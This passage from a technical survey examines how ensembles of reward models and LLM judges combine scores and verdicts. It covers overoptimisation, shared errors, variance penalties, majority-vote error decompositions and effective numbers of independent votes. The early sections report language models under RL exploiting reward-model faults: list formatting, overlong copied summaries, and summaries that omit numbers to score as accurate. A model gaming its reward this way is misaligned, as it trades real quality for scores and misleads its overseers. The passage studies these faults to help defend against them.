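In best-of-n selection with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimising the ensemble's mean reward still led to overoptimisation, but optimising the minimum or penalising the variance prevented it.

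In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to do the same, which considerably limited the language model's improvement. Ensembles of four or five did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but there was little difference between four and five.

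Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between members during reinforcement learning. When they optimised the mean, the variance almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. A variance penalty limited the growth with noisy labels to about 20%. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) explains that such growth occurs because a language model that maximises the ensemble mean soon finds responses that some members, but not all, score too highly.

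This design favours ensembles. The labels were flipped at random, so the flips did not teach the members a consistent preference for, say, long answers. Any bias in the gold model counted as true quality, as with Gleave and Irving's oracle. Human labels can contain systematic biases that every member learns and that do not count as true quality.

### Faults that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences and got less favourable results. The 25 models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but differences appeared when they were used to select outputs. In one test, a reward model with 3 billion parameters chose the best of 64 summaries. By its own scores, the choice was 2.21 points better than a random summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by other models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points,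 about a quarter less than the original 2.21, when scored by models pretrained with a different seed.

When two reward models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 40% if they did not. Reinforcement learning also made the reward models agree less about how to rank responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

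To test ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues combined five models that differed either in their pretraining seeds or only in their fine-tuning seeds. A larger reward model compared the selected responses with ordinary ones. With the largest members and the mean score, the win rates were:

| | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
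| Fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less than which members were in the ensemble. For summaries, the pretraining-seed ensemble won 88.3% of the time with the minimum, 88.9% with the median and 89.5% with the standard-deviation penalty. Among the smallest models, the minimum and the standard-deviation penalty were slightly better than the mean.

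Reinforcement learning moved the language model further than best-of-n did, and overoptimisation appeared. The next table shows the larger reward model's average score for summaries after training with KL penalties of 0.03 and 0.01. The ensembles again used the mean.

| | 770 million parameters, 0.03 | 770 million parameters, 0.01 | 220 million parameters, 0.03 | 220 million parameters, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
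| Single reward model | 1.51 | 1.43 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Fine-tuning seeds | 1.66 | 1.56 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Pretraining seeds | 1.85 | 2.04 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

With the medium-sized reward models, weakening the penalty lowered the score in the first two rows but raised it for the pretraining-seed ensemble. With the smallest models, the score fell in every row, but it fell least for the pretraining-seed ensemble.

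Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific faults in the trained models' responses, and found several that the pretraining-seed ensembles did not prevent:

- The share of assistant replies formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%. In the preference data it was about 8%, among both preferred and rejected replies.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long, and the longest stretch of text they had in common with the post also doubled.
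- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers.

People slightly preferred summaries that were longer and copied more, and training produced summaries that went far beyond any in the data on both counts. Shorter summaries with fewer numbers have less in them that could be wrong, so a reward for accuracy can score them higher even if they are less informative.

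The ensemble's uncertainty estimate did not reflect these faults because its members extrapolated in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. If every member scores somewhat longer summaries higher, they may all score a far longer one higher still, even though none was trained on a summary of that length. The researchers suggest measuring a response's distance from the preference data, which would flag such a summary even if every member gave it a high score.

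### How far best-of-K can overrate its choice

Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on how much an ensemble overrates the response it selects from K candidates. Let z₁, …, z_K be the errors of the ensemble's mean score on these candidates, with offsets set to zero. The selected response's error cannot exceed the largest of these errors, so a bound on the expected maximum is enough.

The derivation assumes that large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution. Formally, there must be a number v such that, for every t,

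E[e^(tz)] ≤ e^(t²v/2).

For normal errors, v is their variance. For any positive t, e^(t · max z) is one of the terms e^(tz₁), …, e^(tz_K), so it is no larger than their sum. Taking expectations gives

E[e^(t · max z)] ≤ K · e^(t²v/2).

Because the exponential function is convex, e^(t · E[max z]) is no larger than the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[max z] ≤ (ln K)/t + tv/2.

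This holds for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K / v), where it equals

√(2v ln K).

A similar argument bounds the quality lost by selecting the highest-scoring response instead of the best one. A response's score is its quality plus its error, and the selected response scores at least as high as the best one. The loss is therefore at most the selected response's error minus the best response's error, and its expected value is at most 2√(2v ln K).

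In the earlier example of four graders, the error variance of the mean was 0.25 with uncorrelated errors and 0.85 with a correlation of 0.8. The table compares the bounds for K = 32 with the expected values when errors and quality are both normal and quality has a variance of 1.

| | v = 0.25 | v = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on overrating | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Expected overrating | 0.46 | 1.29 |
| Bound on lost quality | 2.6 | 4.9 |
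| Expected lost quality | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 increases the bound as much as going from 32 candidates to about 130,000, because the number of candidates affects the bound only through the square root of its logarithm. The bounds are loose, particularly for lost quality. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, the overrating never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the lost quality never exceeded 12% of its bound.

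The bound requires a value for v, which cannot be estimated from the graders' scores because they do not show the shared error. Rare large errors can also make v much larger than the error variance. If the ensemble overrates one text in 1,000 by 10 points, this adds only about 0.1 to the variance, but v must be at least 7.2 to allow for it. A developer who used the variance in place of v would get a limit that is far too low.

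The bound also assumes the errors have the same distribution throughout the search. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that adapt to earlier scores, as long as the errors remain equally well behaved given everything the search has already found. They do not extend it to reinforcement learning in general, where training may move the language model towards text where the errors are larger.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a more optimistic result for ensembles. Under mild assumptions, averaging n reward models brings the trained model's reward towards the ideal at a rate of 1/√n. An error that the members share would still remain, however large the ensemble.

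### Comparing the rules on real answers

Afrin and Shihab also tested six ways of using five reward models to select answers to grade-school maths problems. They measured true quality with an exact check of the final answer. For each of 120 test problems, the reward models scored 32 answers from a small language model that solved only 3% of problems per attempt. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the problems.

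| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on the error covariances | 13 |

The rules differ from the plain mean by at most three problems, and none of the differences is statistically clear. With so few correct answers, the test could easily have missed a modest advantage. It also used a single task and a weak language model, so the ranking may not carry over to open-ended writing.

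Ensembling had a clearer effect. Compared with the average single reward model, the mean of all five selected a correct answer on 2.8% more of the problems (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overrated its selected answer by 0.107 less (interval 0.080 to 0.139). The best single model overrated its choice by 0.104 more than the mean did. All the other rules except covariance weighting also overrated their choices more than the mean did.

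### Treating the reward as a distribution

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives most of the aggregation rules from one formula. It treats the reward for a response as a probability distribution p, such as the ensemble's scores weighted equally. The problem is then to choose a single number, the effective reward, for training to use in place of p.

For a cautious answer, the paper imagines an adversary who can replace p with another distribution to make the expected reward as low as possible. The adversary pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between the new distribution and p. Solving this problem gives

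cautious effective reward = −β ln E[e^(−r/β)],

where E averages over p. An optimistic version follows from the fact that ideal training multiplies a response's probability by e^(r/β). If r is uncertain, one can average this factor over the possible rewards and convert the result back to a reward:

optimistic effective reward = β ln E[e^(r/β)].

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the two formulas become μ − σ²/(2β) and μ + σ²/(2β). The optimistic version adds the variance because a chance of a very high reward raises the average of e^(r/β) more than an equal chance of a very low one reduces it. Adding the variance suits a developer who trusts the distribution, but one who expects the language model to exploit errors should subtract it.

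Suppose two ensemble members score a response 1 and 3, so the mean is 2 and the variance is 1. The table compares the exact cautious reward with the value given by the variance formula.

| β | Exact cautious reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | −3.00 |

The exact reward approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks. The variance formula works well for large β, but at β = 0.1 it gives −3, even though neither member scored the response below 1.

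*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* still recommends the variance formula as a default for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. With five members, even the variance estimate is uncertain by about 71%. The formula's advantage is that β, which the developer has already chosen for the KL penalty, also sets the weight on the variance.

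The resulting penalty can be very strong. Coste and colleagues used a variance weight of 0.1 in the reinforcement learning runs where they tracked disagreement, and found that a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented overoptimisation. For β = 0.01, the formula would set the variance weight at 50, which is 500 times theirs. The paper proposing the formula suggests that tuned weights may be compensating for poorly calibrated variances, and it allows a separate setting for caution. It reports no experiments, so it is not known whether its default improves training.

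The adversary can give more weight to the ensemble's lowest scores, but it cannot introduce a score that no member gave. If every member overrates a response by at least 3 points, even the most cautious effective reward is at least 3 points above the response's true quality.

### What a variance penalty can prevent

A variance penalty protects against errors that differ between members. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* tested a variant that leaves the scores unchanged and multiplies the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its scores. This lets the language model move freely towards responses that the members score similarly, but keeps it close to its starting point where their scores differ.

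The researchers used their ten-member ensemble to train 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with the variance-weighted penalty and 80 with an ordinary KL penalty. A larger reward model served as the true reward. The average true reward was 0.34 with the variance-weighted penalty and 0.31 with the ordinary one, which is not a significant difference. The main effect of the variance-weighted penalty was to reduce the share of runs that ended up worse than the starting model, from 29% to 5%.

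The gains were sometimes much smaller in further tests, where a prompted language model gave each response a range of plausible ratings. With one combination of models, the risk of ending up below the starting point fell only from 48% to 41%. In these tests the training reward was a random number from the range, and the midpoint counted as the truth. The errors were therefore random, and the width of the range showed exactly how large they could be. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* proves that its method lowers the risk under a similar assumption, that errors are normally distributed with mean zero and independent between responses.

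An error shared equally by all members breaks this assumption. It leaves the variance unchanged, so a penalty based on the variance does not offset it. Weighting the KL penalty by the variance may make the problem worse, because the penalty is then weakest on responses that all members overrate equally.

The penalty also makes disagreement less useful as a warning. When Coste and colleagues optimised the mean, the variance grew, which was a sign that the language model had found responses that some members overrated. With a penalty, the language model learns to avoid such responses, so the variance stays low whether it has found better responses or ones that all the members overrate.

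A developer can keep a separate grader out of training to check the results, but this grader may share errors with the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as a grader, and it had learned from the same human preferences as the ensembles it evaluated. They found more overoptimisation when they graded with a prompted language model that had not seen those preferences.

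## Why do the regression decompositions fail for categorical verdicts?

Developers often ask LLM judges for a verdict instead of a number, such as pass or fail, or A, B or tie. Verdicts have no natural average. If one judge prefers A and another prefers B, the midpoint would be a tie, which neither of them chose. Coding entailment, neutral and contradiction as 1, 2 and 3 makes neutral the average of the other two, but a different coding gives a different average. Panels therefore usually take a majority vote. The usual measure of error is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, so its average over a set of items is the error rate.

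The ambiguity decomposition requires squared error and a mean prediction. A panel that uses a majority vote and 0-1 loss has neither, and the effect of disagreement on its error then depends on what the correct verdicts are.

### The same votes with two answer keys

Suppose three graders judge ten responses as pass or fail. They agree on four responses, and all four of those verdicts are right. They split 2–1 on the other six, and each grader is in the minority twice. The table shows two possible answer keys for the six splits.

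| | Majority right on every split | Majority wrong on every split |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts per grader | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average member error | 20% | 40% |
| Panel error | 0% | 60% |
| Effect of voting on error | 20 points lower | 20 points higher |

If the majority is always right, a grader is wrong only on the two responses where it dissents. If the majority is wrong on every split, a grader is wrong on the four splits where it votes with the majority. The votes are the same in both columns, so any two graders differ on four of the ten responses in either case. If the majority were right on three splits and wrong on three, the panel and its average member would both have an error of 30%, so voting would make no difference.

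The decomposition fails for a majority vote because the gap between the average member error and the panel's error depends on the correct verdict. Suppose two members vote pass on a response and one votes fail. If the correct verdict is pass, the average member error is 1/3 and the panel's error is 0. If it is fail, they are 2/3 and 1. With squared error, moving the target changes each member's error by a constant plus a fixed multiple of its score, so the error of the mean score changes by the average of the members' changes and the gap stays the same. This doesn't hold for a majority vote, because a 2–1 vote gives the same verdict as a 3–0 vote.

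As with scores, disagreement puts a lower limit on the graders' average error but not on the panel's error. At least one grader must be wrong on each split verdict, so the average error here is at least 20%.

### Good and bad diversity

For two possible verdicts and an odd number of graders, Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *"Good" and "Bad" Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, worked out what replaces the ambiguity. Let d be the share of graders who disagree with the panel's verdict on an item. If the panel is right, the dissenters are the graders who are wrong, so the average member error is d and the panel's error is this average minus d. If the panel is wrong, the dissenters are the only ones who are right. The average member error is then 1 − d, and the panel's error of 1 is this average plus d. Averaging over all items gives

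panel error = average member error − good diversity + bad diversity.

Good diversity is the part of the average of d that comes from items the panel gets right, and bad diversity is the part that comes from items it gets wrong. In the example, the average of d is 20%. All of it is good diversity under one answer key (20 − 20 + 0 = 0) and bad diversity under the other (40 − 0 + 20 = 60).

Brown and Kuncheva also describe this in terms of wasted votes. The third vote in a correct 3–0 verdict is wasted because two would have been enough, and so is a lone correct vote against a wrong majority. Voting helps most when few correct votes are wasted.

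How much this matters depends on how the correct votes fall. Suppose three graders are each right 60% of the time. In the best case, exactly two are right on 90% of items and none on the remaining 10%, so the panel's error is 10%. In the worst case, all three are right on 40% of items and only one is right on the other 60%, so the panel's error is 60%. The right-hand column of the table above is an example of this worst case. For M graders with an average error of E, the highest possible panel error is

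E · 2M/(M + 1), up to a maximum of 100%.

Nine judges that are each wrong 20% of the time could form a majority-vote panel that is wrong anywhere from 0% to 36% of the time, depending on how often they err on the same cases.

Brown and Kuncheva simulated panels by drawing classifiers at random from a pool of 2,000. Each classifier used a straight line across a square to predict the colours of a tilted checkerboard, and most did little better than chance. Larger panels made fewer errors on average. Some panels of three had much more good than bad diversity, while others had the reverse, and this balance varied less among larger panels. They found it difficult to recommend a direct way to use the decomposition to build a panel, because separating good from bad diversity requires the correct labels.

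Disagreement may still predict the benefit of combining graders, even if no identity guarantees it. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) studied ten measures of diversity based on whether each vote was correct. According to Wood and colleagues, none was more successful than the others. Wood and colleagues tested a measure based on predicted probabilities, using decision trees that classified handwritten digits. When only the number of trees changed, diversity explained over 99% of the variation in how much the ensemble improved on its average member. As with the house prices, the link was weaker when the depth of the trees changed instead, with diversity explaining about 59% of the variation.

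Durrant and Lim (2020), in *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*, report that a model that accounts for diversity fits majority-vote accuracy extremely well. A developer could fit such a relationship on labelled items, but it might not hold for a panel with different members. The results for trees of different depths are a reason for caution.

### Why another voting rule does not help

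Wood and colleagues prove that no replacement for the majority vote avoids this problem under 0-1 loss. Whatever rule the panel uses, the gap between the average member error and the panel error depends on the correct verdict. A single split, with two graders voting for pass and one for fail, is enough to show this. The table gives the average member error minus the panel error for each verdict the panel could return.

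| Panel's verdict | Pass is correct | Fail is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Fail | −2/3 | 2/3 |

A rule that uses only the votes has to pick one of the rows, and neither row has the same number in both columns. With extra categories, the gap still depends on which verdict is correct. If two graders vote for A and one for B, and the panel returns a tie, the gap is −2/3 if A is correct, −1/3 if B is correct and 1 if a tie is correct.

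For some other losses, Wood and colleagues derive a diversity term that doesn't involve the target. Their method combines the members' predictions q₁, …, q_M into the value q̄ with the lowest average loss relative to them. For suitable losses,

loss(t, q̄) = average of loss(t, q_i) − average of loss(q̄, q_i).

This works for a large family of losses called Bregman divergences, but each loss requires its own way of combining the predictions:

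| Loss | Matching combination | Diversity term independent of target? |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | mean | yes |
| Log loss on probabilities | normalised geometric mean | yes |
| Poisson loss, for counts | geometric mean | yes |
| Absolute error | median | no |
| 0-1 loss | majority vote | no |

When a panel splits 2–1 and the majority is right, the formula correctly gives a 0-1 loss of 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. When the majority is wrong, the formula gives 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, but the panel's actual loss is 1.

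Another option is to keep the ordinary mean and accept an approximation. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (Audhkhasi, Sethy and colleagues, 2013) does this for any loss with a continuous second derivative, and derives an upper bound on the ensemble's loss. The bound includes a correction that grows with the members' squared distance from the target, so the approximation can be worst when several members are badly wrong. The result doesn't cover the 0-1 loss, which jumps from 0 to 1 and so lacks the required continuous second derivative.

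### When randomness reduces error

The bias-variance decomposition also fails, even for a single grader, because randomness in categorical verdicts can reduce error as well as add to it. Suppose an LLM judge's verdict varies between runs, and it is grading a response that should pass. If the judge passes the response on 60% of runs, its error rate is 40%. Always returning its most common verdict would reduce the error rate to zero, so the randomness is harmful. If the judge passes the response on only 40% of runs, its error rate is 60%, and always returning its most common verdict would raise the error rate to 100%. In this case, the randomness helps because it sometimes produces the right verdict.

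Researchers have disagreed about what to call variance in these cases. Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, wanted to avoid the negative variances that an earlier proposal allowed. For two verdicts, let p be the probability that the judge says pass and s the share of correct labels that say pass. Their terms are

error = s(1 − s) + (s − p)² + p(1 − p),

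which are noise, squared bias and variance. Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, instead compares each verdict with the most common one. The bias is 0 if the most common verdict is right and 1 if it is wrong, and the variance is the probability of any other verdict. Without label noise, and with two possible verdicts, the error is the bias plus the variance when the bias is 0, and the bias minus the variance when the bias is 1.

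*Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions* (James, 2003) uses the same definitions of bias and variance, but separates variance from the variance effect, which is the change in error that the variance causes. The table applies these definitions to the judge.

| | Right on 60% of runs | Right on 40% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Squared bias and variance, from probabilities | 0.16 and 0.24 | 0.36 and 0.24 |
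| Bias and variance, from the most common verdict | 0 and 0.40 | 1 and 0.40 |
| Variance effect | +0.40 | −0.40 |

All three approaches describe the same errors. In Kohavi and Wolpert's version, variance always adds to the error, so any benefit from randomness appears as lower bias. When the correct verdict is pass, a judge that always returns fail has a squared bias of 1 and no variance. If it starts returning pass on 40% of runs, the variance rises by 0.24 but the squared bias falls by 0.64.

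James objects that this version can assign bias to the best possible classifier. If 70% of people would pass a response, a judge that always passes it has the lowest achievable error rate, but its squared bias is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The objection holds if the target is the majority label, but not if it is the distribution of human labels.

With three or more verdicts, randomness helps only if it leads to the right one. James gives an example that works equally well for comparisons between two responses. Suppose 50% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B and 10% call it a tie. Two judges both say B half the time, but one usually says A otherwise and the other usually says tie:

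| | A | B | Tie | Error | Variance | Variance effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B, otherwise usually A | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.59 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| B, otherwise usually tie | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.71 | 0.50 | +0.11 |

The two random judges have the same variance, but that variance slightly reduces the error of one and considerably increases the error of the other. A developer who measured only how often each judge changed its verdict could not tell them apart.

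Measured variance can depend heavily on the definition used. James simulated a decision tree that sorted points into 26 classes and had an error rate of 33.5%. Its variance was 16.8% by Kohavi and Wolpert's definition, 25.1% by James's and only 1.3% by an earlier one from Dietterich and Kong. The variance effect was 8.2 points. Although variance can reduce error in theory, it increased the overall error in every example that James examined. The classifiers' most common answers were usually right in these examples, and variance increases error when that is so. It is more likely to reduce error on items that a judge usually gets wrong.

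### Scoring the share of votes

One way to recover an exact decomposition is to score the share of votes instead of the majority verdict. Code pass as 1 and fail as 0. On a response with two votes for pass and one for fail, the mean is 2/3 and the ambiguity is

(1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9)/3 = 2/9.

Suppose two of three graders vote pass (1) and one votes fail (0). If pass is correct, the graders' average squared error is 1/3, because only one of them is wrong. The vote share has a squared error of (1 − 2/3)² = 1/9, which equals 1/3 − 2/9. If fail is correct, the graders' average squared error is 2/3, and the vote share's is (2/3)² = 4/9, which equals 2/3 − 2/9. The ambiguity is 2/9 in both cases.

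Over all ten responses in the earlier example, the average ambiguity is 13.3%. Using the vote share therefore reduces squared error from 20% to 6.7% with the favourable answer key and from 40% to 26.7% with the unfavourable one. The majority vote lowered error by 20 points with the favourable key but raised it by 20 points with the unfavourable one.

This identity also explains why Kohavi and Wolpert's terms always sum to the error. For a single verdict coded as 0 or 1, squared error equals 0-1 loss. If the correct verdict is certain, their squared bias is the squared error of the judge's average verdict, and their variance p(1 − p) is the ambiguity. The terms decompose the error of one randomly chosen verdict, not of a majority vote.

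For more than two categories, one can code each category separately and add the squared errors. Take the ten judges whose votes on the wet-coat item matched the human distribution of 60, 30 and 10%. If that distribution is the target, the average squared distance of a single verdict is

0.6 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 1.26 = 0.54.

The ambiguity is also 0.54, so the panel's error is zero.

However, a vote share isn't a decision. A developer who must accept or reject a response will normally accept one with a 2/3 share for pass. If it should have failed, the decision is completely wrong, even though the squared error is only 4/9. Reducing the squared error can also leave every decision unchanged or make some of them wrong. Suppose the correct verdict is pass on two items, and the share of votes for pass changes from 51% and 0% to 49% and 49%. The average squared error falls from 0.62 to 0.26,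 but the panel now gets both items wrong instead of one. As with numerical scores, calculating the average member error still requires an answer key.

### Scoring probabilities

If graders give probabilities, log loss has another exact decomposition. A grader's loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the correct verdict. The matching combination is the normalised geometric mean, which multiplies the graders' probabilities for each verdict, takes the M-th root, and rescales the results to sum to one. For two verdicts, this is the same as averaging the log-odds.

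Suppose one judge gives a response a 50% chance of being correct and another gives it 90%. The odds are 1 and 9, and their geometric mean is 3, which gives a combined probability of 75%. If the response is correct, the judges' average loss is 0.40 and the combined loss is 0.29. If it is incorrect, the average loss is 1.50 and the combined loss is 1.39. Combining the probabilities reduces the loss by 0.11 either way, and a developer can calculate this reduction without knowing whether the response is correct.

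With the ordinary mean of 70%, the reduction would be 0.04 if the response is correct and 0.29 if it is not. Wood and colleagues prove that the ordinary mean never has a higher log loss than the average member, but the size of its advantage depends on the target. Neither combination is always better, since in this example the geometric mean has the lower loss if the response is correct and the ordinary mean does if it is not.

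Ensembles of reward models use the geometric mean whenever they average their margins, because a Bradley-Terry margin is the log-odds of a preference. In the earlier paper on margin losses, Wood and colleagues show exactly which losses on averaged margins have a variance term independent of the target. If ℓ(v) is the loss for a margin v in favour of the correct answer, the slopes must satisfy

ℓ′(v) + ℓ′(−v) = constant

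for every v. This means that reversing the correct answer changes the loss by a fixed multiple of the margin. The Bradley-Terry loss, ln(1 + e^(−v)), meets the condition because reversing the answer adds exactly v. The reversal therefore adds the average margin both to the members' average loss and to the ensemble's loss, so the gap between them does not change.

The exponential loss e^(−v), which some boosting methods use, does not meet the condition. Averaging two models with margins of 0 and 2 reduces this loss by 0.20 if the margins favour the correct answer and by 1.48 if they favour the wrong one.

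Log loss needs probabilities, which a judge that only returns verdicts doesn't provide. It also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If one judge gives the correct verdict a probability of zero, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other judges' probabilities, and the panel's loss is infinite. Like squared error on vote shares, log loss requires an answer key and doesn't measure decisions directly, since probabilities of 51% and 49% for the correct verdict have almost the same loss but lead to opposite verdicts.

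### Grades from 1 to 5

Under many rubrics, judges give a grade from 1 to 5. These grades have an order, so treating them as unrelated categories discards information. When the correct grade is 5, 0-1 loss penalizes a 4 as much as a 1. If three judges give 1, 4 and 5, a vote has no winner, even though two gave high grades.

Treating the grades as ordinary numbers allows the ambiguity decomposition, but it assumes that the steps between grades are equal. Suppose one response gets grades of 3, 3 and 3, and another gets 2, 2 and 5. Both have a mean of 3. If the step from 4 to 5 is worth twice as much as the others, the 5 counts as 6 and the second response has the higher mean. If that step is worth half as much as the others, the 5 counts as 4.5 and the first response has the higher mean. The decomposition is exact in each case, but the numbers it decomposes depend on the choice of scale.

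The median avoids some of this, since stretching the scale doesn't change which grade is in the middle. It is also the matching combination for absolute error, the number of steps between a grade and the correct one. But absolute error has no diversity term that is independent of the correct grade. For example, the grades 1, 4 and 5 have a median of 4. Their average error exceeds the median's error by 4/3 if the correct grade is 4, but by 2/3 if it is 5.

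| Correct grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average member error | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Error of the median | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in error | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The median's absolute error is two thirds of a step larger than the judges' average if the correct grade is 1, and one and a third steps smaller if it is 4. The mean's absolute error would never exceed the judges' average, but would equal it if all the judges erred in the same direction, however much they disagreed.

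Under absolute error, the same bias can also add different amounts of error, depending on how human grades vary. In an example adapted from James, a judge gives every response a 5, while the median human grade is 4, so its bias is one step. If 5% of people give a 3, 50% a 4 and 45% a 5, always answering 5 adds 0.1 steps to the average error, compared with always answering 4. If 45% give a 3, 50% a 4 and 5% a 5, the bias is still one step, but it adds 0.9 steps.

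The vote-share method can respect the order of the grades if we replace each grade with four yes-or-no questions about whether the response is worth at least a 2, at least a 3, at least a 4, and a 5. A judge that gives a 4 answers yes to the first three and no to the last. The number of questions a judge gets wrong then equals the number of steps between its grade and the correct one. Squaring the error in the share of judges who answer yes to each question, then adding up the four results, gives what forecasters call the ranked probability score.

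For grades of 1, 4 and 5, the judges split 2–1 on each of the four questions, so the total ambiguity is 4 × 2/9 = 8/9. If the correct grade is 4, the average member error is 4/3 and the panel's error is 4/3 − 8/9 = 4/9. If the correct grade is 1, the average member error is 7/3 and the panel's error is 7/3 − 8/9 = 13/9. The ambiguity is the same for every possible correct grade.

This method scores a distribution of grades, so the developer has to choose a single grade if the task requires one. It also counts every step equally unless the developer weights the questions differently. For example, if the pass mark is 3, the developer could give more weight to the question of whether a response deserves at least a 3, and the decomposition would still be exact.

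## How many independent votes does a panel of graders contain?

How much a majority vote helps depends on how often the graders are wrong about the same items. If their mistakes are unrelated, even a panel of mediocre graders can be very accurate. Condorcet proved this in 1785, and much of the enthusiasm for adding more graders comes from his theorem.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem is about a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter independently picks the correct option with the same probability p. As the panel grows, its accuracy rises and approaches 100% if p is above 1/2, but falls if p is below 1/2.

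With p = 0.68, a panel of nine is right 87% of the time, a panel of 25 is right 97% of the time, and a panel of 99 is almost never wrong.

Without independence, the gains can be much smaller. Suppose 80% of items are easy, so that each judge has an 80% chance of being right, and 20% are misleading, so that each has only a 20% chance. Each judge is still right 68% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But a panel of nine is now right only 79% of the time, and no panel can exceed 80%, because larger panels are more reliably wrong about the misleading items.

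Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, describe a fundamental tension between the theorem's two premises, competence and independence. In the example, the judges' votes on any given item are independent, but the judges are not competent on the misleading items. They are competent across all items taken together, but then their votes are not independent, because one judge's mistake suggests that the item is misleading and that others will get it wrong too. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that larger groups are more reliable, but that the infallibility of huge groups is an artifact of unjustified premises.

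### The effective number of votes

The correlation between judges' errors measures how far a panel falls short of independence. Each judge's verdict on each item is scored 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and φ is the correlation between two judges' scores, averaged over all pairs. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items, they are both wrong on 9% of items when they err independently and on 17% when φ = 0.391.

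By the earlier formula for correlated errors, if k judges each have error variance σ², the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. With n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For nine judges with φ = 0.391, this is 9/4.128, or 2.18. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6.

| Judges | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 20 | No limit |
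|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes at φ = 0.391 | 1.44 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.37 | 2.56 |

The effective number of votes describes the variance of an average, so it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. In the example with misleading items, φ is 0.26 and nine judges are worth 2.9 votes. A second panel could have judges who are also right 68% of the time, but who all copy a single verdict on 26% of items and vote independently on the rest. It would have the same φ and the same number of effective votes, but its majority accuracy would approach 92% as judges are added, compared with 80% for the panel in the example.

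The number of independent votes is more useful for judging the strength of statistical evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* studied ten open-weight judges with an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent votes. If they compare two systems on 100 pairs of responses, their 1,000 votes carry much less information than 1,000 independent observations. On one category of questions, a test that treated all the votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of such samples, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

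### Nine judges and 100 human labels per item

Kohli measured φ for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The value 0.391 comes from the main test, which used 1,000 three-label items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI and counted the majority human label as correct.

To predict how independent judges would have done, Kohli estimated how often each judge mistook each label for each of the others, then simulated votes with those error rates. The simulated panel was about 94% accurate, while the real panel was 72.0% accurate. The simulated accuracy is higher than the 87% for a two-way choice mainly because wrong votes can split between two labels. Kohli repeated the test on preference pairs from RewardBench and on two other parts of ChaosNLI, namely SNLI and AlphaNLI (which asks for the more plausible of two explanations).

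| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

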